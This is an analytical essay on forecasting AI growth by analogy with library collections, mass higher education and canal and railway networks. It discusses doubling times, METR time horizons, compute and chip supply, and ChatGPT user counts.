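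By then the count of volumes was also losing its meaning. A subscription to an electronic journal may serve thousands of readers without adding a volume to the library. The bibliography of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) lists a 2002 project to devise statistics for electronic resources, along with Robert Molyneux's 1994 article *What Did Rider Do?*, which is entirely about Rider's methodology. The measure had been doubtful even for printed books. Rider claimed that a university had to double its library every sixteen years or stagnate, but when Piternick compared the libraries of twenty universities with a ranking of their graduate schools, he found no significant correlation between library growth and rank (−0.24). Library size did correlate strongly with rank (0.87 in 1960), and the leading universities had big libraries that were growing slowly.

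Rider had listed most of what would stop the growth. Yale would have to pay for the miles of shelves and thousands of cataloguers he projected, and he could have asked whether it would. He treated the list as a measure of the future burden, but it was also evidence that the doubling would end.

### Three doubling times for AI

The closest equivalent in AI to Rider's sixteen years is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. In a 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days. In January 2026 it published new estimates of 131 days if the trend starts with the models of 2023 and 89 days if it starts with those of 2024.

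All three figures describe the past, and they lead to very different futures. Suppose that a model has a horizon of one hour.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 39 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 328 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 5,055 hours |

In working time, these are about a week, two months and two and a half years. Rider's long window hid a slowdown, while METR's longest window averages a recent acceleration with slower early years. The latest rate is still not always the one to use. A short window contains few models, so one or two unusually good ones can change the estimated rate a lot, and the Purdue team's recent, consistent data misled them because conditions had been so favourable.

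Like Axford's list, the horizon trend rests on a selection, because METR fits it to the models that were the best of their time. That is reasonable for a question about what AI can do at most, but it makes the trend less informative about the models most people use, which may be cheaper and older. The tasks are selected too, since a test needs work that somebody can time and mark. Much of a lawyer's work can't be tested this way, so a horizon of 39 hours would not mean that a model could do a week of that work, even half the time.

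Libraries can always count more books, but a test of AI models can run out of long tasks. Once models complete nearly every task, the estimate of their time horizon depends on a few of the hardest ones, and beyond those on guesswork. To add longer tasks, METR would have to find people to spend weeks or months doing each one so that it could time them. Without such tasks, the curve could flatten because of the test's limits while the models kept improving.

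### Five more years of training computation

Training computation is easier to compare with Yale's shelves, because it also takes money and physical space. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold each year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 5⁵, or 3,125.

Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs would rise by a factor of 525 in five years, and a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $260 billion.

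The number of chips and the power needed depend on how quickly hardware improves. If new chips do twice as much work every two years, both per second and per unit of electricity, they improve by a factor of 5.7 over five years. The remaining factor of about 550 has to come from using more chips or running them for longer. If a run used 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, a run of the same length five years later would need 55 million chips and 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Letting the later run last three times as long would cut the power to about 18 gigawatts. Developers cannot keep lengthening their runs, though, because a competitor who starts later on newer chips will eventually finish first.

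Supply may be the tighter limit. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold a year takes twice as large a share of the supply each year. If the largest run needs 1% of the supply now, it will need 32% after five years and more than all of it after seven. A company could divert chips from serving its customers for a while, but those customers help pay for the next run.

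Five more years of growth at the present rate is not impossible, but it would require either using a very large share of the world's chips for one model or expanding chip production much faster. If neither happens and training computation grows only as fast as chip supply, it will double about every nine months instead of every five, and will be 98 times larger after five years. The growth rate would then have fallen, as it did at Yale, but growth would still be exponential and very fast. Whether it would later level off altogether depends on ceilings, for which the history of transport networks is a better guide.

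A slowdown in training computation would not by itself show that AI's abilities will stall. Training computation is an input, as books on shelves were. Libraries found ways to serve readers without owning more volumes, and developers may find ways to improve models without larger training runs, such as using better training methods or letting a model compute for longer on each question.

### Checks to make before extending a rate

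Forecasters can fit the trend from several starting dates, publish the whole range, and then check how well the rate has held since it was first stated. One doubling period was enough to show that Rider's rate did not hold, but that took until 1954. METR's rates are much easier to test, because projections from the fastest and slowest differ by a factor of five after a single year.

A growth estimate should select cases by what they were at the start of the period and follow the same ones throughout. Werking found that median spending rose by 463% between 1967 and 1987 for the 68 libraries he could follow throughout, but by only 377% when he compared the libraries of 1967 with the longer membership list of 1987. Estimates of AI growth should likewise state whether they track the record-holding models, one company's models or all released models.

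Before extending a growth rate, it helps to check whether people have counted the same thing all along. Werking's libraries disagreed about whether microfilm and government documents were volumes, and some changed how they counted them between reports. It also helps to ask whether the number would change if the service improved in some other way. If it wouldn't, as when a library adds electronic journals and its volume count stays the same, the trend can end without telling us much about the service.

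The binding limit on a growing quantity is the slowest-growing of the things that have to grow along with it. A forecaster can work out when the quantity will need all of that item. For the training run that starts at 1% of chip supply, this happens in the seventh year. A forecast that runs past such a date should include who will expand the supply and what they will gain by it.

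## Checking what happens to quality as numbers grow: universities

Many research libraries went on serving their readers well after they stopped doubling every sixteen years. An institution can also keep growing while each person in it gets less. People feared this would happen to universities, which grew much faster than libraries in the 1960s. In 1961 The British Journal of Sociology published an article by A. N. Little called "Will More Mean Worse?". The argument was still going about sixty years later, when Marginson (2023), in *Mass higher education and the slow road to freedom*, reviewed a book by the British scholar Peter Scott. Scott thinks that mass higher education has achieved a great deal but is still in a "general crisis".

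The argument lasts so long partly because universities changed their purpose as they grew, so a measure of quality that suited them before may not suit them now.

### Trow's three stages

The best-known account of this change is sociologist Martin Trow's *Problems in the Transition from Elite to Mass Higher Education* (1973). It divides the growth of higher education into three stages, according to the share of each age group that enrols. A country can expand its existing universities without changing their character until they enrol about 15% of the age group. After that it needs new kinds of institution, which can grow until enrolment reaches about 50%. Beyond 50% the country is moving towards universal access and has to create new kinds of institution again. In 1973 only the United States had reached that point.

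| | Elite (up to about 15%) | Mass (about 15% to 50%) | Universal (above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entry means | A privilege | A right for those who qualify | Something close to an obligation |
| Purpose | Shape the mind and character of a ruling class | Teach skills to a wider range of technical and economic leaders | Help the whole population adapt to rapid change |
| Teaching | Tutorials and seminars | Large lectures, with seminars that assistants often lead | Less personal, with more use of television, post and computers |
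| Standards | High, and much the same everywhere | Different in different places | How much the student has gained |
| Who decides | A few people who know one another, and senior professors | Interest groups, junior staff and full-time administrators | The general public, with professional managers |

Trow's explanation starts with what attendance means to students. When 4% or 5% of young people go to university, they see themselves as a small privileged group with common interests. As more go, employers reserve the best jobs for graduates, and not going hurts a person's prospects. Eventually a middle-class family has to explain why a child did not go. Students who feel obliged to attend have different motives from students who feel lucky to be there, and this affects what their teachers can ask of them.

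The parts of a university change at different times. Student numbers nearly always grow first, and universities seldom prepare for the growth. Admission rules follow fairly soon, because they depend on outside pressure. Courses, examinations and teaching methods change last, because academics control them and are, in Trow's view, highly conservative. The main exception was the American land-grant university, a state college that taught farming and engineering alongside scholarship. Its founders designed it for mass education in the nineteenth century, long before students enrolled in large numbers.

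If a college is judged by how much its students gain, it may do best to admit weak students, who have the most room to improve. Trow reported that supporters of open admission used this argument. He wasn't sure it was a good one, but it shows how far standards in the third stage had moved from those in the first.

He also warned against taking the stages too literally. They are "ideal types", simplified models that no real country matches, and the earlier forms survive inside the later ones. *Reflections on the Transition from Elite to Mass to Universal Access* (2005), which revised his account, found elite education still present in the French *grandes écoles*, in German research seminars and among undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then he no longer identified it with any particular subject. In all these places, students had a close and fairly long relationship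 with a teacher, which gave them the ambition to do something important.

The thresholds are rough too. Donald Fisher, reviewing an earlier book by Scott, gives the upper one as 40%. Trow could draw on only a handful of countries, but by 2012, 58 national systems, a third of all countries, enrolled more than half of the age group, according to the Centre for Global Higher Education (2017). In 1971 only 15% of countries had passed even the first threshold.

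Scott (2019) raises a more basic objection in *Martin Trow's elite-mass-universal triptych*, which examines the scheme's "underpinning theory (or lack of it)" and asks how well ideas from the exceptional conditions of post-war America fit other countries and the present century. Scott (2022) gives a reason for doubt in a lecture, *Sagas of contemporary higher education*. He says that the United States built its mass system in the 1960s and 1970s, while social reform was still in favour. In Britain, France and Germany the larger expansion came from the 1990s onwards, when the welfare state was on the defensive. Two countries could therefore pass the same enrolment threshold with very different funding per student, and the enrolment rate wouldn't show which had protected its teaching.

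This seems right, and it weakens the scheme more as a forecast than as a list of things to look for. Trow himself doubted in 2005 that the scheme would predict the next fifty years as well as it had described the last fifty. He added that nobody could know for certain what share of a generation had studied at a university until all its members had died, because people now enrol at any age.

### How fast the universities grew

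The doubling times below assume steady growth within each period. The European student numbers are Trow's. The American ones come from his 1962 article, *The Democratization of Higher Education in America*.

| Country | Period | Students | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1947–1960 | 14,000 to 35,000 | 9.8 years |
| Sweden | 1960–1965 | 35,000 to about 70,000 | 5 years |
| France | 1960–1965 | 200,000 to over 400,000 | Just under 5 years |
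| Denmark | 1960–1966 | 19,000 to 34,000 | 7.1 years |
| United States | 1939–1961 | 1.3 million to 3.9 million | 13.9 years |

Trow describes the Danish growth from 19,000 to 34,000 as a doubling, although it was a 1.8-fold increase. Population growth caused almost none of the American increase. There were about as many people aged 18 to 21 in 1960 as in 1939, but the number of students rose from 14% to 38% of that age group.

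His British figures need more care. In 1973 he cited a projection of between 800,000 and a million full-time students by 1981, and in 2005 he presented the same range as an actual count. He also compared a government committee's forecast for universities alone with a later total for all full-time higher education, which makes the forecast look less accurate than it was.

British growth was also uneven. Trow put full-time enrolment at about 13% of the age group in 1973. In Fisher's figures, participation was still only 14.6% in 1987 but reached 32% in 1995. The two series may not count quite the same things, but a forecaster in 1987 who extended the trend of the previous fourteen years would have expected very little growth, and participation then doubled in about seven years.

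A doubling time of five years is slow compared with the five months for AI training computation. But a university that doubles in five years has to hire as many teachers as it already has, or teach in larger groups. Trow describes the effects of rapid hiring on a department that grows from five members to twenty in three or four years. Most of the new staff come straight from postgraduate study. They set the department's standards, and there are too few older colleagues to pass on the old ones. He thought this made new ideas more likely but weakened the training of both teachers and students.

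### Worse teaching or different students

An average can fall without anyone being worse off. Suppose 100 students enter a university and 80 finish. If the university then admits another 100 with weaker schooling and 50 of them finish, the overall completion rate drops from 80% to 65%, even though the teaching is as good as before. A fall in the average may therefore come from a larger share of newcomers, a lower completion rate within either group, or both.

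Bound, Lovenheim and Turner (2009), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Declined?*, tried to separate these causes in the United States. They compared how many students who left high school in 1972 and in 1992 earned a bachelor's degree within eight years. The share who went to college rose from 48.4% to 70.7%, while the share of those who finished fell from 50.5% to 45.9%. The share of all high school leavers who earned a degree still rose, from about 24% to about 32%.

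The three economists estimated how a student's chance of finishing depended on school mathematics scores, the number of students per teacher and the type of college. They then recalculated how many of the later students would have finished if one factor at a time had kept its earlier distribution. Weaker preparation explained about a third of the fall in completion, and more students per teacher explained about a quarter. The type of college where students started explained about three quarters, because many more of the later students began at community colleges, the two-year public colleges where few go on to a bachelor's degree. The three shares add up to more than the whole fall because other changes, such as better-educated parents, raised completion.

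The main cause of the fall in completion rates differed by type of college. At lower-ranked public universities, extra students per teacher explained more than three quarters of the fall, and students' weaker preparation explained almost none. At community colleges, preparation explained nearly 90% and resources very little. Completion rose at the top 50 public universities and at private colleges.

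Weaker students can't be the whole explanation. College-going rose by 27 percentage points among women and by less than 18 among men. If weaker newcomers alone had lowered completion rates, women's rate should have fallen more than men's. But it hardly changed, while men's fell by 8.5 points.

Completion later recovered, but higher grades explain nearly all of the rise, which makes completion a doubtful measure of quality. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, report that the six-year graduation rate rose from 52.0% for students who entered in 1991 to 59.7% for those who entered in 2010. A fall would have been less surprising, because more young people were going to college and students were spending less time studying. In their analysis of two national surveys, first-year grades account for 95% of the rise.

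Grades also rose at nine large public universities among students with the same entrance scores who took the same courses, which suggests that better students don't explain the rise. The most convincing evidence comes from a public liberal arts college where two required science courses used identical final exams in different years. Students who did equally well on the exam got higher course grades in the later years. Denning and colleagues conclude that colleges had relaxed their standards. The exam evidence covers only one college, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three sets of records.

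If standards also changed between 1972 and 1992, measurement may explain some of the earlier fall too. We also can't join the two papers' figures into one long series, because they report different completion rates for the class of 1992, 45.9% and 48.7%.

Pay is harder for a college to influence than grades. Carneiro and Lee (2011), in *Trends in Quality-Adjusted Skill Premia in the United States, 1960-2000*, estimate that rising enrolment lowered the average quality of American graduates and took 6 percentage points off the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn. Yet the premium rose substantially after 1980, presumably because employers' demand for graduates grew faster than the supply. The premium can therefore rise while the average quality of graduates falls, and the 6-point loss could reflect weaker entrants rather than worse teaching.

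In Europe, the clearest change was in funding and staffing. *From Mass Higher Education to Universal Access* (Trow, 2000) reports that most European systems ended up with fewer teachers per student, because public funding lagged behind enrolment and governments were reluctant to charge fees. Teaching more students for the same money counted as higher productivity, even if nobody had shown that the students learned as much. Trow singled out Britain for heavier workloads and lower morale among academics. Having fewer teachers per student worsens teaching conditions, but the size of the effect on students can't be assumed, because in the American results extra students per teacher mattered a great deal at lower-ranked public universities and very little at community colleges.

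### How elite colleges stayed elite

American higher education tripled between 1939 and 1961, largely by growing outside its most selective colleges. Trow cited figures in 1962 showing that applications to about 20 leading private colleges had tripled since 1940, while the colleges' capacity had grown by only about 20%. These colleges protected their quality by turning applicants away.

California made the division official in a public system with three tiers: the University of California, the state colleges and the junior colleges (now called community colleges). About 70% of newly appointed full-time teachers at the university held a doctorate, compared with 40% in the state colleges and 9% in the junior colleges. A college place therefore meant something different in each tier, though these figures may exaggerate the difference in what students got from their lessons, because a doctorate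 measures training in research rather than skill in teaching.

The word "student" also covered different kinds of enrolment. California's junior colleges enrolled 300,079 people in 1958, but only 91,000 of them studied full time. Another 54,000 studied part time, and 155,000 took classes for adults. Comparing the three tiers by enrolment alone would have made the junior colleges seem much larger than they were.

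### A model that everybody can share

Few writers use the growth of universities as a guide to the growth of AI. Most who discuss the two together ask what AI will do to education. The TIAA Institute (2026) raises the possibility of using AI to reach millions of people who now lack access. An article from IMD, a Swiss business school, suggests that AI could make degrees much cheaper by giving each student something like a personal tutor. In Trow's terms, this would offer the elite form of teaching to everyone. But he thought the value of that form came from a long relationship with a teacher who raises the student's ambitions, which is different from having plenty of good explanations.

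Universities and AI companies differ in the cost of adding users. At 20 students per teacher, a university that grows from 30,000 students to 60,000 needs 1,500 more teachers. Once a company has trained a model, it can use that model to serve another million people. Its cost per user is *F*/*n* + *c*, where *F* is the cost of training, *n* the number of users and *c* the cost of serving each of them. If training costs $500 million and serving a user costs $10 a year, the first year's cost is $510 per user with a million users, $15 with 100 million and $10.50 with a billion.

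The new users don't get an inexperienced teacher, as new students might in Trow's department. The remaining $10 still matters, because it pays for chips and electricity. That amount depends on the size of the model and how long it computes for each question. A company that is short of chips can cut that time, pass questions to a smaller model or limit how many each person may ask. These measures have roughly the same effect as larger classes at a university, but they are harder for users to see.

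Prices suggest that *c* has fallen very quickly for a given level of ability. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In August 2025 it charged $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that does better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. The output price fell 30-fold in 29 months, halving about every six months. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by 49% a year, which would explain only a 2.6-fold drop. Smaller models, better methods and perhaps lower profit margins must explain the rest.

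The price of an answer fell by less than the price of a token. GPT-5 mini can work through a problem in hidden text before it replies, and the customer pays for that text too. If an answer now takes five times as many tokens, its price has fallen by a factor of six, not 30. Even a sixfold fall is far larger than anything universities have experienced, since a tutorial still takes an hour of somebody's time.

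### What carries over to AI

AI companies sort their users into tiers even though they could give everybody the same model. In August 2025, a million tokens of output cost $10 from GPT-5, $2 from GPT-5 mini and $0.40 from GPT-5 nano. People who used ChatGPT without paying got GPT-5 up to a limit, after which the service switched them to the mini version. The most expensive personal subscription included a stronger version, GPT-5 Pro. Free users therefore got a weaker service, but the difference depended partly on how much they used it. Students at California's junior colleges, by contrast, had different teachers from the university's for all their lessons.

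The AI tiers also improve in a way that university tiers don't. GPT-5 mini, the fallback for free users in 2025, outperformed the best model that OpenAI sold in 2023. People on a lower tier may soon get what others recently paid for, but by then those others have something better. The remaining gap matters for claims about inequality, because a student competing for a job against someone with a stronger model is still at a disadvantage, even if her own model would have been the best two years earlier.

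Disputes over university standards apply almost unchanged to AI. "AI gives good medical advice" may be true of the most expensive model but not the cheapest, just as "American colleges got worse at graduating students" was true of only some colleges. Two people who disagree may have used different tiers. AI test scores raise the same suspicion as grades, because a developer can train a model on questions like those in the test. Denning and colleagues could rely on an exam that stayed the same from year to year. A test for AI must also stay secret, or its questions may end up in the training data.

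Trow's percentages do not carry over to AI. Fifteen per cent was roughly the point at which European universities reached the limits of their traditions, organisation and money, and nothing comparable happens to a model when 15% of adults use it. His sequence from privilege to right to obligation is more promising. An employer might first allow a few staff to use AI, then offer it to everyone, and finally ask why somebody isn't using it. Researchers could test whether this happens by asking employers the same question each year, without assuming in advance where the turning points lie.

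The same arithmetic of averages applies to AI, and it can make improvement look like decline. Suppose ten million people use a model that answers 80% of their questions correctly. Two years later, their model gets 90% right, and 90 million newcomers use a cheaper model that gets 75% right. The average has fallen to 76.5%, although the first group gets better answers and the newcomers previously had no model. A researcher could check whether quality really fell by testing the model each group actually receives on the same unpublished questions at both dates, and reporting the results for each group separately.

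## Measuring how fast a network reaches people: canals, railways and roads

Unlike a university, which can take students from anywhere, a canal or railway serves only the places near it, so its reach depends on how much its owners have built and where. Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, fitted growth curves to two centuries of records on canals, railways and roads in several countries. His results give a good idea of how long such networks take to spread. They also suggest that it is hard to tell, partway through, how far a network will eventually extend.

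### How long the building took

For most networks Grübler used the logistic curve

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where N(t) is the network's length at time t and the ceiling, K, is its final length. He measured speed by the time a network took to grow from 10% to 90% of K. At 10% the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) equals 9, and at 90% it equals 1/9, so the two dates fall ln 9 / r years before and after the halfway date, t₀. The time between them is 2 ln 9 / r, or ln 81 / r. For American railways r was about 0.0806 a year, which gives 4.394 / 0.0806, or 54.5 years.

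The lengths below are in thousands of kilometres. They come from Grübler's fitted curves, not from yearly counts.

| Year | English canals | American canals | British railways | American railways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.1 | 0.05 | | |
| 1810 | 4.7 | 0.2 | | |
| 1820 | 5.1 | 0.7 | | |
| 1830 | 5.4 | 2.3 | | |
| 1840 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 1850 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 18.6 |
| 1860 | | 6.8 | 13.8 | 39.9 |
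| 1870 | | | 20.2 | 81.7 |
| 1880 | | | 25.1 | 153.5 |
| 1890 | | | 28.5 | 252.5 |
| 1900 | | | 30.6 | 354.5 |

The curves smooth out booms and are least accurate at the start. Grübler puts American railways in 1840 at a little over 4,500 km, but the curve gives 8,500 km. He used a Gompertz curve for British railways, a lopsided S that climbs quickly and levels off slowly. The English canal figures seem to include rivers that engineers had improved before the first big canal opened in 1761.

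English canals took 84 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their final length, and American canals took 31. The Americans started later, but both countries stopped adding canals around 1850 to 1860. The same growth took 57 years for British railways, which peaked at 32,800 km in 1928, and 55 years for American railways, which peaked at 482,700 km in 1929. Reach can also shrink, as it did when the United States closed more than 4,000 km of its 6,860 km of canals between 1861 and the end of the century.

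The spread of surfaced roads in the United States took 64 years. On the fitted curve, their length grew from 0.6 million km in 1920 to 1.9 million in 1940, 3.9 million in 1960 and 5.3 million in 1980. But the total road network grew only from about 5 million km in the early 1920s to 6.2 million in 1985. Most of the growth in surfaced roads came from surfacing existing ones, which improved the network's quality more than its reach. British figures depend heavily on what counts as a surface. Britain had about 160,000 miles of crushed-stone road by 1870, yet by a later and stricter definition only 7% of its roads had a surface in 1920, and 24% by the mid-1930s.

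### Places that waited

By 1836 railways covered England and parts of Belgium, and had started separately around Lyon and in Austria and Bohemia. By 1846 they had reached Scotland, Wales, part of Ireland and most of central Europe. Southern Scandinavia, most of European Russia and part of the Balkans had them by 1876, and Greece came last. In the United States railways spread from east to west, and the network in the West never became as dense as in the Midwest or the Northeast.

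Countries that started late usually built faster but stopped at a lower density of track. Russia took only 37 years to go from 10% to 90%, but it ended with far less track for its size than Britain or Germany. In 1925 the leading railway countries had 2.0 km of line per 100 square kilometres of land, compared with 0.6 km in the rest of the world. Japan was the main exception, since it began in the 1870s and still built a dense network. A forecaster who expected latecomers to catch up would have predicted the timing correctly but overestimated how much railway they would build.

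The ranking of countries also depends on whether we divide railway length by area or by population. In 1925 Britain had 16.0 km of railway per 100 square kilometres and the United States had 4.3. Per 10,000 inhabitants, Britain had 8.8 km and the United States had 38.1. Americans had four times as much railway per person as Britons but were more likely to live in a county without a line nearby. Both measures show reach only roughly, because a train can pass a village without stopping.

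### Speed, safety and gauge

In the middle of the eighteenth century, passengers travelled at about 3 km an hour on average, and goods moved at half that speed. A 300 km journey took passengers 100 hours. By 1850, the best French road services reached 12 km an hour, which cut the same journey to 25 hours. *AI is the new iron road*, an essay by a railway writer, describes how trains then cut journeys from days to hours, though builders with picks and shovels took most of the century to lay the lines. Canals were slow, but they carried heavy goods cheaply and fairly reliably, except when the water froze or ran short.

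Trains could not run between lines of different gauge, the distance between the rails. The Great Western Railway in England laid its rails just over 7 feet apart, while most other British companies used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two gauges met, as at Gloucester, passengers changed trains and porters unloaded every wagon. Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines in 1846, but the Great Western ran broad-gauge trains until 1892. Much of the American South used a 5-foot gauge until 1886, when crews moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Before the change, the total length of American railways overstated how far a loaded wagon could go.

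Safety also lagged behind the growth in the railways' length. According to the same essay, railways did not widely adopt safety standards until the end of the nineteenth century. In the United Kingdom, Parliament did not require passenger trains to have brakes that worked on every carriage until after a collision near Armagh killed about 80 people in 1889. By then British railways had reached more than 80% of their final length.

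### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Suppose two networks each start with one unit of length and at first double every period. One can grow to at most 100 units and the other to at most 1,000.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After two periods, nobody could tell the networks apart with ordinary records. After four, the gap is 14%, which a boom or a change in counting method could easily hide. The difference becomes obvious only when the smaller network passes the midpoint of its growth, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

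Forecasting from real records is harder, because the forecaster doesn't know the shape of the curve either. Grübler fitted several S-shaped curves to American railway data up to 1920, when the network was about 90% complete. The estimated ceilings ranged from 309,000 to 496,000 miles, while the true peak was 300,000 miles. Every curve fitted the past data well, with an R² above 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). For Britain, with data up to 1912, the estimates ranged from 30,900 to 37,400 km, and the true figure was 32,850 km.

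The Gompertz curve fitted British railways best but overestimated the ceiling for American railways by 65%. Grübler could choose the right curve for each country because he already knew how large both networks had become. He also cites a rule of thumb from simulations by Debecker and Modis that the estimate of the ceiling, K, should be within 20% once at least half the growth is complete, if the records are reasonably accurate. That rule assumes the curve really is logistic, and the American results suggest that this assumption can matter more than the quality of the data.

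A ceiling can also rise. The number of cars in the world first followed a curve that levelled off at about 35 million in the 1930s, when cars had replaced horses on the roads. People then began to use cars for commuting, holidays and long journeys, and by 1984 there were 365 million. Grübler fitted a new ceiling of 464 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 404 and 524 million. The world now has more than a billion cars. Grübler had correctly identified the first ceiling as the limit of one use, but his method could not account for uses that had barely begun or countries where few people yet had cars.

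Grübler is more optimistic about forecasting canals. He thinks somebody could have predicted the end of English canal growth as early as 1800, before steam railways existed. This is plausible, because the network was about 70% complete by then. But Parliament had passed more than 80 canal acts within a few years in the 1790s, and a forecaster during that boom would have had good reason to expect more growth.

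### Reach is not economic effect

A network can reach nearly everyone and still add little, if people had a good alternative. The economist Robert Fogel applied this idea to American railways in 1964. He asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same farm goods by the next best means, mainly boats and wagons. The difference is the social saving:

social saving = (cost by the next best means − cost by rail) × quantity carried by rail.

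Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, reports that Fogel's answer was at most 2.7% of national output. Fogel called this an upper bound because if transport had cost more, people would have shipped less and avoided some of the extra expense by growing different crops or selling closer to home.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured the effect through land. They calculated each county's "market access", which is roughly

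market access of county o = Σ (cost of trade between o and d)^(−θ) × population of d,

added up over all other counties d. The exponent θ is larger when trade falls off more sharply with cost. A county's access could therefore improve because of a new line hundreds of miles away. They then estimated how much farmland rose in value as access improved between 1870 and 1890. By their estimate, removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%.

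The two percentages measure different things, so this result contradicts Fogel less than it seems to. Yearly income from farmland was a small part of the economy, and Donaldson and Hornbeck put the yearly loss at about 3.2% of national output, only somewhat above Fogel's figure. The remaining difference comes from the method. Fogel had to work out freight bills for a country without railways, while land prices reflect what buyers thought a better-connected farm was worth, including gains that never appear on a freight bill.

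Hornbeck now argues that the gains could have been much larger than either estimate. Both estimates treat the rest of the economy as efficient, so that an extra plough is worth about what it costs to make. NYU's *Spotlight*, a profile of his co-author Martin Rotemberg, explains what happens when the economy is inefficient. If a workshop sells ploughs for $12 that cost $10 to make, and a railway lets it sell 1,000 more, society gains $2,000 on top of any saving in freight. Fogel's formula leaves that gain out. The assumption behind his upper bound then makes his estimate too low instead of too high, because the more trade responds to cheaper transport, the more he misses. The size of the estimate therefore depends partly on how inefficient the economy was before the railway came.

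Measuring what a chatbot saves also requires knowing what its users would have done without it. If most of them would have found the answer with a search engine in another minute, the saving could be modest even with a billion users. But if the chatbot leads a small firm to take on work it would otherwise have refused, that work could be worth more than the time saved.

### Counting ChatGPT's users

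The longest public series on AI's reach is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users. The figures below come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 9 months |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 6 months |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 8 months |
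| February 2026 | 900 million | 24 months |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 39 months |
| October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 8 months |

In August 2026, ChatGPT's weekly user count looked like a logistic curve close to its ceiling. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*) and had missed that target by more than half a year. A forecaster could reasonably have put K a little above a billion. Two months later the count was 20% higher. Part of both the pause and the jump may come from the reporting, because OpenAI chooses when to publish and gives round numbers ("more than 900 million"). In December 2026 the figure was still "more than 1.2 billion".

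The famous figure of 100 million users in January 2023 does not belong in this series because it was an estimate of monthly users by the bank UBS. OpenAI's first weekly figure came ten months later. Despite the fast growth, a Pew Research Center survey, which Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* lists under May 2023, found that only 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

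The count of paying users has a similar fault. ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) reports that it doubled from 50 million to 100 million between February and December 2026. But IT之家 points out that the later figure combines individual subscribers and business seats. In February there were more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business seats, so the like-for-like increase was about 70%.

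### A service on a network that already exists

Comparing ChatGPT's users with railway passengers would make AI's spread look misleadingly fast, because ChatGPT runs on phones and connections that people already have. The fair comparison is with a service that also spread over an existing network. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats AI as the fourth wave of computing, after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.

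Grübler's records include the example of cars, which spread over a road network that already existed. In 1904 the United States had 154,000 miles of surfaced road and only 55,000 cars. Cars there took about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of the combined number of cars and transport horses. In Britain, the same rise in their share of private passenger vehicles took about 16 years. Each of the networks took much longer to build. But an existing network does not guarantee speed. Steamships used the same seas as sailing ships, yet took 55 years to go from 10% to 90% of the world's merchant tonnage. Chatbots differ from ships, which are expensive and last for decades, because a person can try a chatbot for free without giving anything up.

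Facebook is a closer match for ChatGPT, which reached a billion weekly users about three years and eight months after its launch. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook six years to its first billion, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives it eight and a half. The two figures probably differ because they use different starting dates, since Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006. Facebook's billion also counted monthly users, which is an easier threshold to reach than a billion weekly users.

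On the other hand, ChatGPT had a much larger network to spread over. About 2.5 billion people were online in 2012, when Facebook passed a billion users, and about 6 billion were online in 2025. A billion users was therefore 40% of the people online for Facebook, but about 17% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT still grew faster, since Facebook had fewer than 100 million users at the same age, but ChatGPT's lead is smaller as a share of the people online.

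The starting date matters for older technologies as well. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, cites a typical gap of 15 to 40 years between an invention and its first practical use. We leave out those years if we count from launch day for AI, or from 1825 for railways, which had served coal mines as horse-drawn lines long before.

A worldwide total also doesn't show who the users are. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South. Income was not the only influence, since the estimate was 64% for the United Arab Emirates and 28% for the United States. Counts of ChatGPT users can't settle such comparisons, because OpenAI doesn't offer the service in China, where people use Chinese models. For the roughly two billion people who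 are still offline, the railways, which spread more slowly, are the better guide, because somebody has to build the connection first.

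## Comparing the size of an investment: railways, telecoms and data centres

Chatbots spread through phones that people already owned, but companies still have to pay to build the data centres that run them. So the most common historical comparison in 2025 and 2026 was between spending on AI and past spending on railways, each as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

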